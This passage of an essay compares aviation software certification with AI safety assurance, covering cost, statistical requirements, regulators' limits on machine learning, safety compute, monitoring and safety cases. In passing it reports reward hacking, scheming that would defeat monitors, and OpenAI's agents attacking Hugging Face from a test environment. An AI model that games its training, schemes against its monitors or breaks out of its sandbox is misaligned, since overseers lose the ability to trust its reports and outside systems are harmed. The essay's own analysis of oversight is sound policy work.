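But unlike AI developers, these companies have competitors that must produce the same evidence, so they can pass the cost on without losing sales to a cheaper, unchecked rival. They can also spread the cost over many years. If assurance costs $100 million and the design sells for 20 years, that is $5 million a year. If an AI developer spends the same amount on a model it replaces after six months, that is $200 million a year, unless much of the evidence also applies to the next model. Test suites and monitoring systems may be reusable, but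 one model's test results are weak evidence about another model.

### Checking a model against requirements

Most verification under DO-178C compares the software with something that engineers have written down. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (weights) set by training, and engineers have much less to compare it with. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that the intended behaviour emerges from the training data rather than from statements of what the software shall do. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

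Code coverage also loses its value for neural networks. Every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Full coverage from one test achieves none of the three purposes Rushby identifies for the level A coverage rule in ordinary software: making the tests thorough, forcing engineers to write detailed requirements and exposing code that can never run.

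Aviation's requirements are incomplete too, so the gap between the fields is smaller than this suggests. Most failures of flight software come from wrong requirements, and MCAS did what Boeing had specified. AI developers also write specifications of how their models should behave. In the Windows on Theory post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, counts compliance with these specifications among the measures that are improving, though his graphs sketch his intuitions and don't plot data. Compliance is still harder to check in AI, because someone has to judge whether a model's answer was honest or helpful, whereas a test can show directly whether a fuel pump started.

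Engineers can also write statistical requirements. Bezzecchi and his co-authors report that the FAA expects applicants to state how precise a model must be, how large its expected error is and how confident they are in that estimate. Applicants must also address how the model behaves inside and outside its intended conditions, how much a disturbed input changes the output, and whether the data cover every valid input.

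Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway, and it must be accurate to within 5% on at least 99.9% of daylight approaches. Testing it on about 3,000 representative approaches without a larger error would show with 95% confidence that it meets this requirement. The calculation is valid only if the test approaches are representative, which engineers can define for runways by listing airports, weather and camera angles. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list, because users can ask it anything.

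### What regulators allow machine learning to do

Aviation authorities have so far kept learned software out of the most critical functions. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out its limits in March 2024 in the second issue of a concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 it proposed formal rules to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

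A draft third issue of the concept paper followed in June 2026, and EASA (2026) describes it as the last issue under its current plan. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, and *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out its scope.

The table also draws on Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* for the proposed rules and on mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the third issue. Supervised learning means training on examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning means training without labels.

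| Document | Status | What it allows or covers | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance, March 2024 | Supervised learning up to level C; unsupervised learning at level D | Levels A and B; reinforcement learning; systems with full authority to act |
| EASA proposed rules | Proposal, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised systems that assist people or work with them | Reinforcement learning and generative AI, until a later extension |
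| EASA concept paper, third issue | Draft, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, advanced automation and, under strict criticality limits, off-the-shelf language models | Artificial general intelligence |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Supervised learning up to level C, with no learning in service | Levels A and B; security; human factors |

EASA stopped at level C in 2024 because it had little experience of such systems in service, and because some of the hardest objectives at levels A and B had no accepted way of meeting them. One difficult objective is a generalisation bound, a guarantee about how a model will perform on data it hasn't seen. The simplest bound in statistical learning theory holds with 95% confidence:

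true error ≤ error on the training examples + √((ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and *N* is the number of different models that training could have produced. A tiny network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has an *N* of 2^80,000. Keeping the last term down to one percentage point would take about 277 million examples.

Testing the finished network on fresh data needs far fewer examples, about 15,000, because *N* is then 1. But a margin of one percentage point is too wide for a function that must almost never fail. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, and EASA has run a research project on practical ways to demonstrate them.

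The draft standard has the same ceiling as EASA's guidance for aircraft, but for air traffic control it extends to the second most critical of four software levels, which EASA's guidance excludes. The committee began work in 2019, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. It aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target of 31 December, with a report on reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

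This standard would not cover frontier models, even at level D, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Its omission of security also matters more for these models, since much of their danger comes from misuse.

The FAA has taken a different route and learns from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what new evidence was needed at little risk, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed to a method of showing compliance. This case was unusually easy because the older algorithm presumably gives the right answer for any input, so engineers could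 check the network's answers against it.

The authorities also disagree about which evidence matters. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules. If the two authorities don't agree, applicants may have to certify twice, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear could make the technology too expensive to use.

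ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, when an industry needs something before a full standard is ready. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists ISO/PAS 8800 beside ISO 22440, a broader draft on AI and functional safety with an appendix on qualifying AI tools. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they can use a neural network to recognise pedestrians without prior approval from an authority. The same kind of technology is therefore barred in one regulated industry and subject to a largely voluntary process in another.

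Aviation's level A figures all come from conventional software, which weakens the case for copying its assurance shares. A developer who thinks that an AI model could cause a catastrophe might look to level A for a benchmark, but there is no cost figure for a neural network at that level because aviation has no agreed way to approve one.

EASA's draft third issue includes a partial exception for AI systems that make flying safer overall. Their required level could fall by one, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This would allow some useful systems to be certified, but it would not provide a method for the hardest cases.

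### Can safety research use much more compute?

A verification budget mostly pays for work that engineers already know how to do. A manager who needs level A coverage tests for 50,000 lines of code can estimate how many people the work will take and expect them to finish it. Alignment researchers still have to invent many of their methods, so doubling their budget may not double their progress.

This difference is real but easy to overstate. Nearly half the effort on the seL4 proof went into new tools and libraries, and Airbus used unit proof for years before the aviation standard fully supported it. Some AI safety work is also closer to routine checking than to research. A developer can run existing evaluations on each new model, or monitor more of its agents, without waiting for new methods.

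Compute is a harder test, because moving from 6% to a third of R&D would take 5.7 times as much safety compute, and moving to a half would take 8.5 times as much. Suppose that a research project spends a fraction *w* of its time waiting for computation and the rest on thinking, programming and reading results. If *k* times the compute makes the computation *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *w* + *w*/*k*).

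| Time spent waiting for computation (*w*) | 5.7 times the compute | 8.5 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times as fast | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5 |

If people are the bottleneck, even unlimited compute hardly helps. The formula leaves out the benefit of larger experiments that researchers could run only with more compute. It also treats the human part as fixed, but AI agents that write code and analyse results would shorten it while using more compute themselves.

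Barak argues that safety research has to learn to use compute well. In the Windows on Theory post, Barak accepts that models have become better aligned as they became more capable, but doesn't think the improvement has kept up with the rising stakes. Developers still haven't fully solved dishonesty, vulnerability to deliberate attacks, or reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. They also have to monitor and align systems made up of vast numbers of agents, not just a model in a single conversation.

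Barak doubts that one clever idea will fix these problems and expects many rounds of experiments. AI can help with the experiments, but Barak thinks developers can't wait for it to solve alignment, because companies will keep giving it higher-stakes work in the meantime. The field therefore needs ways to "productively scale up compute" to improve honesty, intent-following and monitoring. In terms of the formula, researchers have to find useful projects with a high *w*.

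This is an argument that such projects are needed, but it doesn't show that they exist. The complaints from OpenAI's superalignment team suggest that safety researchers could have used more compute in 2024, but not that they could have used 8.5 times as much.

Monitoring is the clearest place to spend more. Barak thinks that people can no longer supervise models reliably at scale, but that developers can still improve alignment because one model can monitor another. The compute needed rises in proportion to the amount of work monitored. OpenAI estimates it at about 20% of that work's inference compute, and a second monitor of the same kind would presumably add another 20%.

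A second monitor adds less safety if it misses the same things as the first, just as independently written versions of a program often fail in the same cases. The approach also depends on models not scheming, that is, not pretending to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. Barak sees no very significant scheming so far, but warns that it would make alignment hard even to measure. If models did scheme, nobody could trust reassuring results from additional monitors.

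A developer could probably put several times as much compute into monitoring and evaluations fairly soon. We don't know whether alignment research could use that much, and setting a large target before the projects exist would encourage waste or the relabelling of other work as safety work.

### One model for every use

Certified software is much cheaper when engineers can keep most of the code out of the strictest certification level. A general AI model has no obvious non-critical part to separate, because the same weights that correct a pupil's homework can also search a bank's software for weaknesses. If the worst use determines the level, the whole model falls under the strictest one.

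Aviation also allows little separation between the parts of a learned system. In a conventional design, engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level because another component backs it up. EASA's 2024 guidance doesn't allow this for anything inside an "AI/ML constituent", the package that contains a model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs.

Developers can still limit what a model is able to affect by restricting its permissions, keeping it off certain networks and checking its output before anything acts on it. EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to software tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on that output unchecked in safety-related work. A model would therefore need little assurance of its own if it wrote proofs for a trusted checker, but a great deal if it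 set drug doses without review.

Grading by use has a limit, though, because an AI model can do harm before anyone has chosen a use for it. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. An unfinished flight-control program can't do similar harm from a laboratory bench, so aviation can wait to approve a product until it is about to enter service, but that approach would start too late for AI.

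The lack of separation also has a financial advantage. An aircraft maker has to pay for separate evidence about the fuel system and the brakes, whereas an AI developer who makes a model more honest improves every product built on it and can spread the cost over the revenue from all those products.

### What counts as safety spending

Aviation's shares mostly divide one group's working hours by another's, but AI developers spend more on computers than on staff. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and at most $2.9 billion on staff. A share measured in working hours therefore doesn't apply directly to an AI developer's budget.

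Suppose that half of Anthropic's staff costs, a typical share in aviation, and 6% of its R&D compute had gone to safety. Safety would then have accounted for about $1.7 billion of $7 billion, or 24%. A critic who looked only at compute would say the company was spending almost nothing on safety, even though its staff spending would look as careful as an avionics supplier's.

This problem may shrink as AI takes over more of the work in both fields. When a model writes an avionics supplier's tests and proofs, part of the assurance cost also becomes a computing cost. But training a frontier model still has no real equivalent in avionics. It is more like running a very expensive machine for months than writing a program, and a company can double what it spends on training without giving reviewers any more text to read.

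What counts as safety spending is also disputed, because much safety work improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training, began largely as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots worth paying for. Counting all such work as safety can make a developer's safety budget look generous when part of it went to building what the developer wanted to sell. Anthropic counted none of it when it arrived at 6%, which leaves out work that may prevent real harm.

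Safety and commercial motives overlap in aviation too. Detailed requirements make software both safer and easier to maintain, and airlines wouldn't buy avionics that kept failing even if there were no regulator. A certification authority doesn't have to decide which motive led to a test, because it only assesses whether the test is adequate. The distinction matters only when someone wants to calculate what percentage of the work counts as safety work.

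Measuring certification overhead instead of a share avoids part of the problem. For an AI developer, the overhead is what it spends beyond what it would have spent if it cared only about sales. That would include most of the spending on extra containment for an unreleased model, but little of the spending on making the model better at following instructions. As in aviation, someone would have to guess what the purely commercial version would have cost.

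### Fixing the evidence or fixing the budget

The most serious objection to a spending benchmark is that certification sets requirements, not budgets. DO-178C lists what a developer has to show, and the cost is whatever that takes. Harpia planned for 1,257 person-months and needed 1,780. If its plan had been a spending target, the team would have met it with 29% of the work left.

A spending target also gives no sensible stopping point. A company could spend a third of its budget on safety and still have a dangerous model, or make a narrow model safe for much less and then have to keep spending to meet the target.

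The case for a target is that frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C's 71 objectives. Rushby describes writing a standard as a social process in which an industry and its regulators work out, but don't record, a general safety argument for a whole class of products. Aviation has had decades to do this for conventional software, but its committee on machine learning still hasn't published its first standard after seven years. A minimum for safety compute could start much sooner, because auditors can count processor-hours even when nobody agrees on what would make a model safe.

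Safety cases are another way to proceed without a detailed standard. Suppose OpenAI claims that a new model can't reach the internet from its training environment. The evidence might include a description of the network, attempts by security staff to break out, and tests in which a strong model looks for gaps. If any attempt succeeds, the claim fails, and the company has to fix the gap and test again, even if it has spent its safety budget for the year.

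OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly resembles software certification because its requirements depend on how dangerous a model is, not on what the company has spent. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

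In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI considered the framework outdated and was rewriting it. In November, the company announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Requiring a review before each wider use deals better with harm during development than a single approval at the end would.

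Safety cases suit AI because a developer can write one for a model that no existing standard fits. Rushby also points out that a standard whose argument is implicit may require too little in some areas without anyone noticing. Reviewers have a chance to find these gaps when the argument is explicit.

Safety cases are easiest to get wrong when much of the evidence is new, as it is for AI. The people who write a standard draw on a whole industry's experience, while someone writing a safety case may be working alone. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case was worthless even though the technology was familiar, and a case for a frontier model has to rely on tests and monitors that developers have used for only a few years.

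Much therefore depends on who reviews the case. At level A, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to verify much of the work, and the certification authority can refuse approval. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company that wants to release the model makes the final decision. Outside evaluators could provide a stronger check, but Mills reports doubts about some of them too, because of their close ties to the industry and a shared pool of investors and funders.
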